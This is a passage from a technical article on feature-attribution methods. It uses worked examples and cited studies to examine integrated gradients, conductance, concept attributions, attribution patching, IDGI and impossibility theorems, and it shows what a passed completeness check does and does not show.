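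C = ∫₀¹ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ × ∂hₖ/∂hⱼ × ∂F/∂hₖ dα

For each path from an input to the output, the integrand is the input's change multiplied by the slope of every link on the path. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole network is the sum over paths of the product of these slopes, so the contributions of all paths add up to the output difference. Adding only the paths that start at one input gives that input's IG attribution, and adding only those that pass through one hidden unit gives that unit's conductance. Any grouping that puts each path into exactly one group therefore gives scores that add up to the output difference.

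In the toy model at a = 1, b = 2, the four paths have these scores:

| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The last two columns come from path patching, which feeds the baseline into some paths and the actual input into the others. The product ab appears only when both of its paths are kept. The third column therefore counts it twice, once for each path removed, and the last column, which keeps only one path at a time, doesn't count it at all. The contribution is the average of the two effects. In this model that average is also the path's Shapley value, but the two can differ in other networks.

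Input a raises the output by 1 along one path and lowers it by 1 along the other, so its total is 0. Such cancellation is common in trained networks. In a model of the mouse retina with 256 paths for each cell, the magnitudes of a typical cell's path contributions add up to about six times their net total.

### How many steps the paths need

The paper's convergence study uses a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. It follows one neuron in the first hidden layer, from which 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths lead through the other two layers to the logit for the digit 3. The study computes each path's contribution for all 1,012 validation images of a 3, with a black baseline and between 8 and 512 steps.

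The completeness error was already below 1% of the output difference with 8 steps. But this error covers all the paths in the network, whose contributions add up to the same total as the ordinary IG attributions at that step count. A small error is therefore only weak evidence that the contributions of the 16,384 paths through the neuron are accurate. The neuron was active somewhere between the baseline and the input for 561 of the images. For 179 of these, all its path contributions were exactly zero with 8 steps, because the neuron was inactive at every sampled point. With 16 steps, this still happened for 38 images.

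To test the ranking, the study measures what share of the 10, 100 or 1,000 paths with the largest contributions is also in the corresponding list from 512 steps. With 64 steps, the overlap was above 0.9 for the vast majority of images, and the errors of the individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. The overlap figures for 8 and 16 steps leave out the images where every contribution was zero, so they overstate how accurate the ranking is at those step counts.

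In the retina model, the ranking settled first. The ten strongest paths of every cell were the same with 4 steps as with 128, whereas the completeness error kept falling by a factor of four with each doubling, to about 0.016% at 32 steps. ViT-B/16 needed many more steps:

| Photographs | Steps | Error, % of the output difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pill bottle | 128 | 1.8 |
| Pill bottle | 256 | 0.9 |
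| Pill bottle | 512 | 0.2 |
| Mailbag | 512 | 0.05 |
| Tape player | 512 | 0.1 |
| Convertible | 512 | 1.1 |

Each figure is the error of an average over 50 photographs, so a single photograph may need more than 512 steps.

Large networks have too many paths to list. A network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 10²⁸. The paper's search algorithm found the 100,000 strongest of these in 11 minutes on a laptop. Their scores don't have to add up to the output difference, because the unlisted paths can account for a large share of it. Ordinary IG gives the total for all paths, so that share is easy to calculate.

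### Concepts and sparse features

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so researchers replace a layer's activations with a learned set of concepts, such as "wheel" or "fur". An encoder computes how strongly each concept is present, and a decoder turns these strengths back into activations. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few concepts are active for any one input. The reconstruction is rarely perfect, which is a second reason the concepts' scores may not add up to the change in the output.

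Suppose a layer has the activations (3, 1), and the rest of the network computes the logit 2z₁ + z₂ + 1, which is 8. A single concept has direction (1, 0) and strength 3, so the decoder reconstructs the activations as (3, 0). The logit computed from this reconstruction is 7. Without the concept it would be 1, so the concept gets a score of 6. Adding the baseline of 1 gives 7, which equals the output of the reconstructed model but is 1 less than the output of the original.

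Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, give the two comparisons separate names. Both start from the baseline plus the sum of the concept scores:

- The additivity error is its distance from the output of the reconstructed model.
- The attribution error is its distance from the output of the original model.

The distance between the two models' outputs is the fidelity error. All three are root-mean-square averages over a dataset, so

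attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

In the example, the additivity error is 0 and the other two errors are 1. This is typical when the decoder and the rest of the network are both linear apart from constants. Kůr and colleagues prove that the scores are then the same, with no additivity error, under three common rules: inserting one concept into an empty set, removing one from the full set, and multiplying each concept by its gradient. A developer who compares the sum of the scores only with the reconstructed model's output will therefore find no error, even if the reconstruction is poor.

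They tested this on ResNet-50 with five ways of learning 5, 25 or 50 concepts. For the four methods with a linear decoder, including a sparse autoencoder, the additivity error was below 0.00002, so the attribution error was the fidelity error. The fifth method had a nonlinear decoder, and the next table shows its errors with 50 concepts learned from the last convolutional stage. The attribution errors are approximate because they come from multiplying the ratios in the paper by its theoretical bounds.

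| Rule | Additivity error | Attribution error |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 3.49 | about 7.4 |
| Removal | 4.20 | about 3.8 |
| Gradient times concept | 0.06 | about 5.5 |

Gradient times concept is almost additive, so the fidelity error must also be about 5.5. The removal scores are far from adding up to the reconstructed output, but their sum is closer to the original output than the reconstructed output is, because two errors of opposite sign partly cancel. A low attribution error is therefore not enough to show that the concepts reproduce the model, so it's best to report the fidelity error too.

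Kůr and colleagues trained new output layers to recover the original logits from the concepts, but these reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. This suggests that most of the error came from information missing from the concepts rather than from the output layer.

Treating the reconstruction error as one more concept restores the sum. In the example, the error is (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1), which adds 1 to the logit. The concept's score of 6, the error's score of 1 and the baseline then add up to 8. Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery, a method from 2023, includes such a remainder and is therefore complete when the output layer is linear. If the rest of the network is nonlinear, the error term still makes the reconstruction exact, but the scores must also be computed with a complete rule, such as IG from zero to the actual values of the concepts and the error.

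The error term has no meaning that a person could name, so its score shows how much the concepts leave unexplained. If it received 5 of the 7 units in the example, the scores would still add up exactly, but the explanation would be of little use. The baseline for the comparison should be the output with all concepts and the error term set to zero, not the output for a black image.

### Attribution patching

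Researchers who look for circuits, the small parts of a language model that carry out a particular task, often start with activation patching. They run the model on two matched prompts that differ, for example, in a name, and copy one unit's activation from one run into the other. The change in the output is the unit's effect. GPT-2 Small has about 10,000 connections between its components, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), and each one takes a separate run to test.

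Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient. For a unit whose activation differs by δ between the two prompts, the estimate is

∂F/∂h × δ

Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in a unit's activation, and it fails completeness for the same reason that gradient times change fails for inputs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the leading error is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the unit's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the unit. Most of this curvature comes from the layers after the unit. Measured over the whole network, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the unit's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

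The estimate can fail badly where the gradient is small. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that attribution patching scores in fully trained models were negatively correlated with the measured effects, and it uses IG on the components to correct this. The common variant in circuit discovery is EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, 2024). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with gradients accumulated along the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings. A unit then no longer gets a score near zero just because the output is flat at one end of that line.

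This is still not conductance. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the unit's total change, whereas conductance multiplies the two at each point and then averages. The results agree if the unit changes at a constant speed, as the input embeddings do, but hidden units generally don't. For example, let h = x² and F = h², with x going from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, and h is the only hidden unit:

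| Method | Score of h |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching, gradient at x = 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at x = 1 | 2 |
| EAP-IG | 2/3 |
| Conductance | 1 |

With more steps, the EAP-IG score settles at 2/3, so a residual of −1/3 remains even when the integration is accurate. EAP-IG still gives a better estimate where the gradient at one end is misleading, and circuit discovery mostly needs a ranking. Some ways of combining the scores also break completeness. For example, *Beyond Patching* describes scoring a unit by summing the absolute scores of its connections, so scores of 3 and −3 give 6 instead of 0.

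Zhang and Wang correct the estimate differently, by computing the error term ½δᵀHδ and adding it. This takes about three times as long as a single backward pass. To flag units that need correcting, they divide the size of the error term by the size of the original estimate. In the example, the gradient at x = 1 gives an estimate with magnitude 2 and an error term of 1, so the ratio is 0.5. Adding the error term gives the exact effect. For larger changes, they split the change into K steps and correct each one, so the bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/K².

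On the hardest of the smaller test cases, the stepwise correction was more accurate than IG and used less than a third of the compute. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, IG takes an estimated 25 GPU-days per task. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%.

Even the exact effects of patching units one at a time don't have to add up to the output difference. Suppose the output is the product of two units that both go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone changes nothing, so both effects are 0, and attribution patching estimates both correctly. Patching the two together raises the output by 1. Zhang and Wang note that such joint changes add cross terms between units, which their correction leaves out. They also note that the computation needed to measure all the cross terms would grow with the square of the number of units.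 Conductance gives each unit 1/2, because it follows both as they change together.

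## What a passed check does not show

The completeness check tests only the sum of the attributions, so it misses errors that leave the sum unchanged. Accurate attributions also pass the check when they explain a different change from the one the user cares about.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose F = x₁² − x₂² + x₃, and all three features go from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, and the exact IG attributions are 1, −1 and 1. With a single step, the right-endpoint rule evaluates the gradient at the input (1, 1, 1), where the slopes are 2, −2 and 1. Every feature changes by 1, so these are also the attributions. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are double their exact values, but the two errors cancel and the residual is 0.

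| Steps | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.01 | −1.01 | 1 | 0 |

Checking each short stretch of the path separately doesn't reveal the errors. The slope of the output along the path is s(α) = 2α − 2α + 1 = 1, so the errors cancel at every point.

Comparing the individual attributions at different step counts does reveal the problem, but some measures show it much more clearly than others. Achara and colleagues use both cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors of signed scores, and relative distance, which also compares their sizes. Between one step and two in the example, the cosine similarity is 0.995, close to the maximum of 1, but the distance between the two vectors is 30% of the length of the second.

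Some errors pass both tests. If a bug swaps the rows and columns of a square heatmap, almost every score ends up on the wrong pixel, but the sum is still correct and the scores still converge. Testing the code on a model whose correct scores are known can expose this kind of bug. For x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with every feature going from 0 to 1, the code should return 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The weights have to differ because a swap could not be detected if they were equal.

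### Sums that are correct by construction

Dividing the output difference equally among the features always passes the check. In the example above, each feature would get 1/3, including x₂, which lowers the output. The split doesn't depend on the gradients, so replacing the network's trained weights with random ones would leave every pixel with the same share. Randomizing the weights is therefore a useful test, because a heatmap that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network has learned.

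Rescaling the scores to match the change in output also guarantees that they add up to it. Let F = x₁² + x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1. The output rises by 2, with exact attributions of 1 and 1. Estimating them with one right-endpoint step gives 2 and 1, which add up to 3. Multiplying both by 2/3 gives 1.33 and 0.67, which add up to 2, but x₁ still gets twice as much as x₂ because rescaling can't change the proportions.

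Rescaling can also magnify small errors when the raw scores nearly cancel. Suppose the output rises by 0.5 and the raw scores are 1.00 and −0.99. Their sum is 0.01, so the scaling factor is 50 and the scores become 50 and −49.5. If the second raw score were −1.01 instead, the factor would be −50 and the scores would become −50 and 50.5. A change of 0.02 in one raw score would therefore reverse the signs of both final scores. Recording the residual before rescaling keeps the original error visible.

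Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, build the correct sum into every step of the path. Their method, Important Direction Gradient Integration, works with the path of IG or of a variant such as Guided IG or BlurIG. For each step:

1. Run the model at the start and end of the step, and calculate the change in output, d.
2. Compute the gradient at the start, with slopes g₁ to gₙ.
3. Give feature i the score d × gᵢ² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²), and add it to the feature's total.

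The fractions add up to 1, so the scores for each step add up to d, the change in the output over that step. These changes add up to F(x) − F(x'), so the residual is zero, apart from rounding, for any number of steps. The only exception is a step where every slope is zero, because the formula then divides by zero.

Yang and colleagues motivate the formula by splitting each step into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. For a small step, the perpendicular part hardly changes the output, so they treat the attributions it produces as noise and remove them.

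But removing that part changes what the scores mean. For F = x₁² − x₂² + x₃, IDGI's scores approach 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44 as the number of steps grows, while IG gives 1, −1 and 1. The feature x₂ lowers the output but gets the same positive score as x₁, because squaring the slopes removes their signs. The formula also ignores how far each feature moves. If F = x₁ + x₂ and only x₁ changes, from 0 to 1, IDGI still gives each feature 1/2.

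Yang and colleagues state that IDGI gives up linearity, the requirement that the attributions for a weighted sum of models equal the same weighted sum of each model's attributions. They consider this acceptable because people usually want to explain a single nonlinear network. In their tests on 11 ImageNet classifiers with 200 steps, IDGI improved every metric for all three path methods. For IG on InceptionV3, the insertion score rose from 0.348 to 0.478.

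Singhi and Kumari repeated most of these tests on ten of the models with 128 steps and mostly confirmed the gains. The insertion score rose for IG and Guided IG on all ten models, but for BlurIG it fell by at most 0.007 on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2. IDGI also slightly worsened IG on ResNet152V2 in two tests that restore the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image. Singhi and Kumari suggest that the residual connections in all four of these networks may be the cause, but they don't test this.

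They also found that IDGI depends more on the step count than ordinary IG does. On InceptionV3, increasing the steps from 8 to 128 raised the insertion score for IG by 0.024. With IDGI, the score more than doubled, rising by 0.224 to 0.419, while the residual stayed at zero by construction. Singhi and Kumari attribute this dependence on step count to IDGI's formula, which treats the output as linear over each step, an approximation that is accurate only for small steps. Users of IDGI therefore have to compare the attribution scores at different step counts. Sampled Shapley values need a similar comparison, because their sum is exact after a single random order.

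IDGI's heatmaps changed much less than those of the underlying methods in Singhi and Kumari's JPEG test. They measured the change by the mean squared difference between heatmaps, which also depends on the size of the scores. If the output is a probability that rises along the path, IDGI's scores are all positive and add up to at most 1, whereas IG can have much larger positive and negative scores that cancel. Smaller scores could therefore explain part of why IDGI's heatmaps changed less, unless the heatmaps had the same scale.

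### Accurate attributions for the wrong difference

When Achara and colleagues checked XU-RS, they found scores that added up correctly but explained the wrong change. For the paired medical questions, the scores were meant to explain how much the decisive test result changes the credal width, the measure of uncertainty.

To use the version without the result as a baseline, the researchers first had to align it with the other version and run it with that version's attention mask and token positions. The alignment could drop or repeat some tokens. This preparation altered the baseline's credal width, and with it the difference for IG to explain:

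| Case | Change from the original baseline | Change from the prepared baseline | IG residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.479 | +0.003 | 0.000011 |
| 2 | −0.538 | −0.165 | 0.0000005 |
| 3 | −0.630 | −0.427 | 0.000007 |
| 4 | −0.619 | −0.083 | 0.000007 |

In the first case, adding the test result lowered the width by 0.479. Compared with the prepared baseline, however, the width rose by 0.003, and IG's attributions added up to almost exactly that rise. Someone who saw only the attributions and the residual would conclude that the model was about equally uncertain on the two questions. Preparing the baseline had already changed the width by −0.481, so none of that change could appear in the tokens' scores. Even in the third case, where preparation had the least effect, about a third of the drop was missing from the comparison with the prepared baseline.

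A user can detect whether preparation has altered the baseline by running the model on it before and after, without computing any attributions. The same test is useful for images if the software crops or resizes the baseline. If the two outputs differ substantially, the user needs to choose a different baseline or state that the explanation concerns the altered one.

Even without any alteration, a baseline can also be unsuitable if it is unlike anything the model saw in training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set a separate requirement, validity, which means that training must have covered the altered inputs that define an attribution. An all-zero vector usually fails this requirement. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked tokens, so a mask is a valid way to represent a missing word.

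A mask would also be a valid starting point for IG, but the path from it to a word passes through mixtures of the mask and word vectors, which the model hasn't seen in training. Madsen and colleagues avoid these mixtures by replacing the whole token with a mask and recording the change in the logit. Those changes don't generally add up to the output difference, so this approach doesn't guarantee completeness.

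### Many attributions have the same sum

Even with exact arithmetic and a suitable baseline, completeness does not determine how to divide the change among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with min(x₁, x₂), which rises from 0 to 1 as the features go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). On the straight path, x₁ is always the smaller feature, so IG gives it the whole increase and gives x₂ 0. The Shapley value instead switches the features to their final values one at a time and averages over the two orders. The minimum stays 0 until both have switched, so the second feature to switch gets the whole increase, and each feature averages 1/2.

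Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". IG's result is useful for finding which feature limits the output, and the equal split for finding which features had to change for the output to rise at all. Here x₂ is not the limiting feature, since raising it beyond 3 would not change the output.

Other paths produce every split in between. For example, a path can raise x₁ to 0.3, then x₂ to 3, then x₁ to 1. The output rises by 0.3 while x₂ moves and by 0.7 in the last step, so the scores are 0.7 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂. The residual is also zero.

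How a method defines an "absent" feature can affect the scores as much as the choice of path. Suppose the model is F = x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁, with 0 and 1 equally common. At (1, 1) the output is 0.5 above average. One version of the Shapley value replaces absent features with random values from the data and gives x₁ the full 0.5. Another version uses the average output among examples with the same values for the known features. Because x₁ is always 1 when x₂ is 1, this version gives each feature 0.25, even though the model's output does not depend on x₂.

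Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that such choices explain many disagreements between methods. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, including the baseline and the path. A practical test for an individual explanation is to repeat it with another reasonable method or baseline and see whether the conclusion still holds.

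### Friedman's theorem

Adding requirements to completeness narrows the choice of methods. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that Friedman published in 2004, from research on sharing the cost of a joint project. As they state it, path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) (a feature with no influence gets zero) and implementation invariance (networks that compute the same function get the same attributions).

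This version is too strong, because the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms but averages over many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct it by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as the features move from the baseline towards the input. For analytic functions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and the new axiom are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any feature. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along kinks.

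Without the extra axiom, a method could double the scores from one path and subtract those from another. For the function x₁x₂, with inputs going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), raising x₂ first gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Raising x₁ first gives the reverse. Doubling the first pair of scores and subtracting the second gives 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. These scores add up to 1, the change in the output, and satisfy the original four axioms, even though raising x₂ never lowers the output.

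The corrected theorem still allows both IG and the Shapley value. To single out IG, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restrict the choice to single paths that never reverse. They also require that interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores, and that the scores not depend on a feature's units. IDGI fails the units requirement. For x₁ + x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), it gives each feature a score of 1, but measuring x₂ in units a tenth as large changes the scores to 1.98 and 0.02.

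Another of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's characterisations uses proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's score must be proportional to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2), the output is 27, and IG gives 9 and 18. The Shapley value gives 10 and 17, which are not proportional to the features. They admit that proportionality seems more natural for dividing profits among investors than for explaining a model. They also doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose.

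### Why a complete score can't predict the next change

A user may want to know what would happen if a feature changed from its current value, such as whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that, for a rich enough class of models, complete and linear methods can't guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing.

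A model with a single feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare two models:

- Model A is f(x) = x.
- Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, and then falls with a slope of −1, so f(1) = 1.

Models A and B each have a single input feature, x, and both outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires x to get a score of 1 in both. But increasing x to 1.1 raises the output of model A to 1.1 and lowers that of model B to 0.9. Every complete method gives x the same score in both models, so choosing a different path or adding more axioms can't reveal this difference.

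The theorem extends this to models with many features. The user sees the attributions and has to decide, say, whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases within a small window around its current value. Let specificity be the probability of correctly answering "rises" and sensitivity the probability of correctly answering "falls", each for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method, and every way of turning its scores into an answer,

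specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so guessing already reaches the limit.

Linearity has a narrower meaning here than in Friedman's theorem. If a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, every feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. IG and SHAP both satisfy this.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously across the window and that the baseline includes values outside it. If the baseline is the training data, one suitable example outside the window is enough. The theorem also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the window with a piecewise linear function outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal the model's behaviour.

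The proof uses a model that depends only on the feature in question. By completeness and linearity, that feature's score is the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. Whatever shape the function has inside the window, bending it up or down outside the window changes the average baseline output, and so can produce any score. A model that rises in the window and one that falls there can therefore have identical attributions, and the user must answer "falls" with the same probability p for both. The chance of being right is then 1 − p for the rising model and p for the falling one, which add up to 1.

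A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature is unimportant. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. The theorem shows that this inference isn't safe in general. The plain gradient fails completeness, but it is reliable for deciding whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature.

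Bilodeau and colleagues also consider very simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time whenever the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1, but the result needs a further condition, such as baselines that average zero. With n = 2, the signs differ 31% of the time for baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, but less than 1% of the time for a single baseline of 0.9, which also meets the stated condition.

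### Tests on trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, and trained networks may not be as bad as that. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues used eight standard datasets of tables and images. For each, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 examples. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 evenly spaced values.

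One task was to predict whether increasing or decreasing the feature would give a higher average output. The other was to detect features whose changes made the output vary unusually strongly, as a developer might to check whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in an X-ray. SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing on both tasks. On simple tabular data, gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, could do better.

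On images, all the methods did about as poorly as guessing, including those that don't satisfy completeness, so completeness can't be the whole reason they failed. The experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, and a single pixel may have too small an effect for any of these methods to predict well. The tabular results are better evidence that complete methods have a particular weakness on these tasks.

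### How far the objection reaches

Defenders of complete methods can reply that the theorem concerns a use the scores were never meant for. Completeness concerns the change in output from the baseline to the input, which is 1 in both model A and model B, so a score of 1 is correct for both. Bilodeau and colleagues agree that requiring scores to add up to something meaningful is generally a poor fit for questions about changes near the input. The reply works when an insurer is explaining why one customer pays more than another, but not when it is advising that customer on how to pay less.

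A second reply is that a worst-case theorem is weak evidence about the networks people use, because training might rarely produce shapes like Model B's sharp bend just before the input. This is a fair criticism of the theorem alone, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that structure from the data or the training procedure could help. But IG and SHAP also did poorly on the trained networks they tested, so anyone relying on such structure needs evidence that it helps with their particular model.

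Sundararajan and colleagues defend axioms by arguing that experiments are hard to interpret. If removing the top-ranked pixels barely changes the output, the cause could be the attributions, the model or the unnatural images that removal creates. That objection is weaker against these experiments, because the correct answer was the model's own output on specified inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue more generally that axioms expose shortcomings in existing methods and help researchers choose one for a particular context. The theorem is compatible with both benefits, and complete methods are still useful for dividing up a known change.

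Choosing the baseline to match the question can also avoid the problem. If a customer asks about raising her credit score from 600 to 650, the baseline can be her current record, and the input can be that record with the score changed to 650. Only one feature changes, so IG gives it the whole output difference, which is the correct answer. But the completeness check already requires the two model outputs, and subtracting them gives the answer without any attribution.

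Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test in general, which means defining the question and running the model on the relevant changes. Testing 20 values of each feature in a loan model with ten features takes 200 runs. The same test on every colour value in a 224 × 224-pixel photograph would take about three million, so attributions are still useful for deciding which changes to try first.

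Madsen and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal requirement, called agreement. The scores must predict the effect of a specified change before anyone makes it, and

|observed change − predicted change|

must stay within a chosen tolerance. In models A and B, reading the score of 1 as a constant slope predicts that the output will rise by 0.1 when x goes from 1 to 1.1. That is right for model A, but the output of model B falls by 0.1, so the prediction is off by 0.2.
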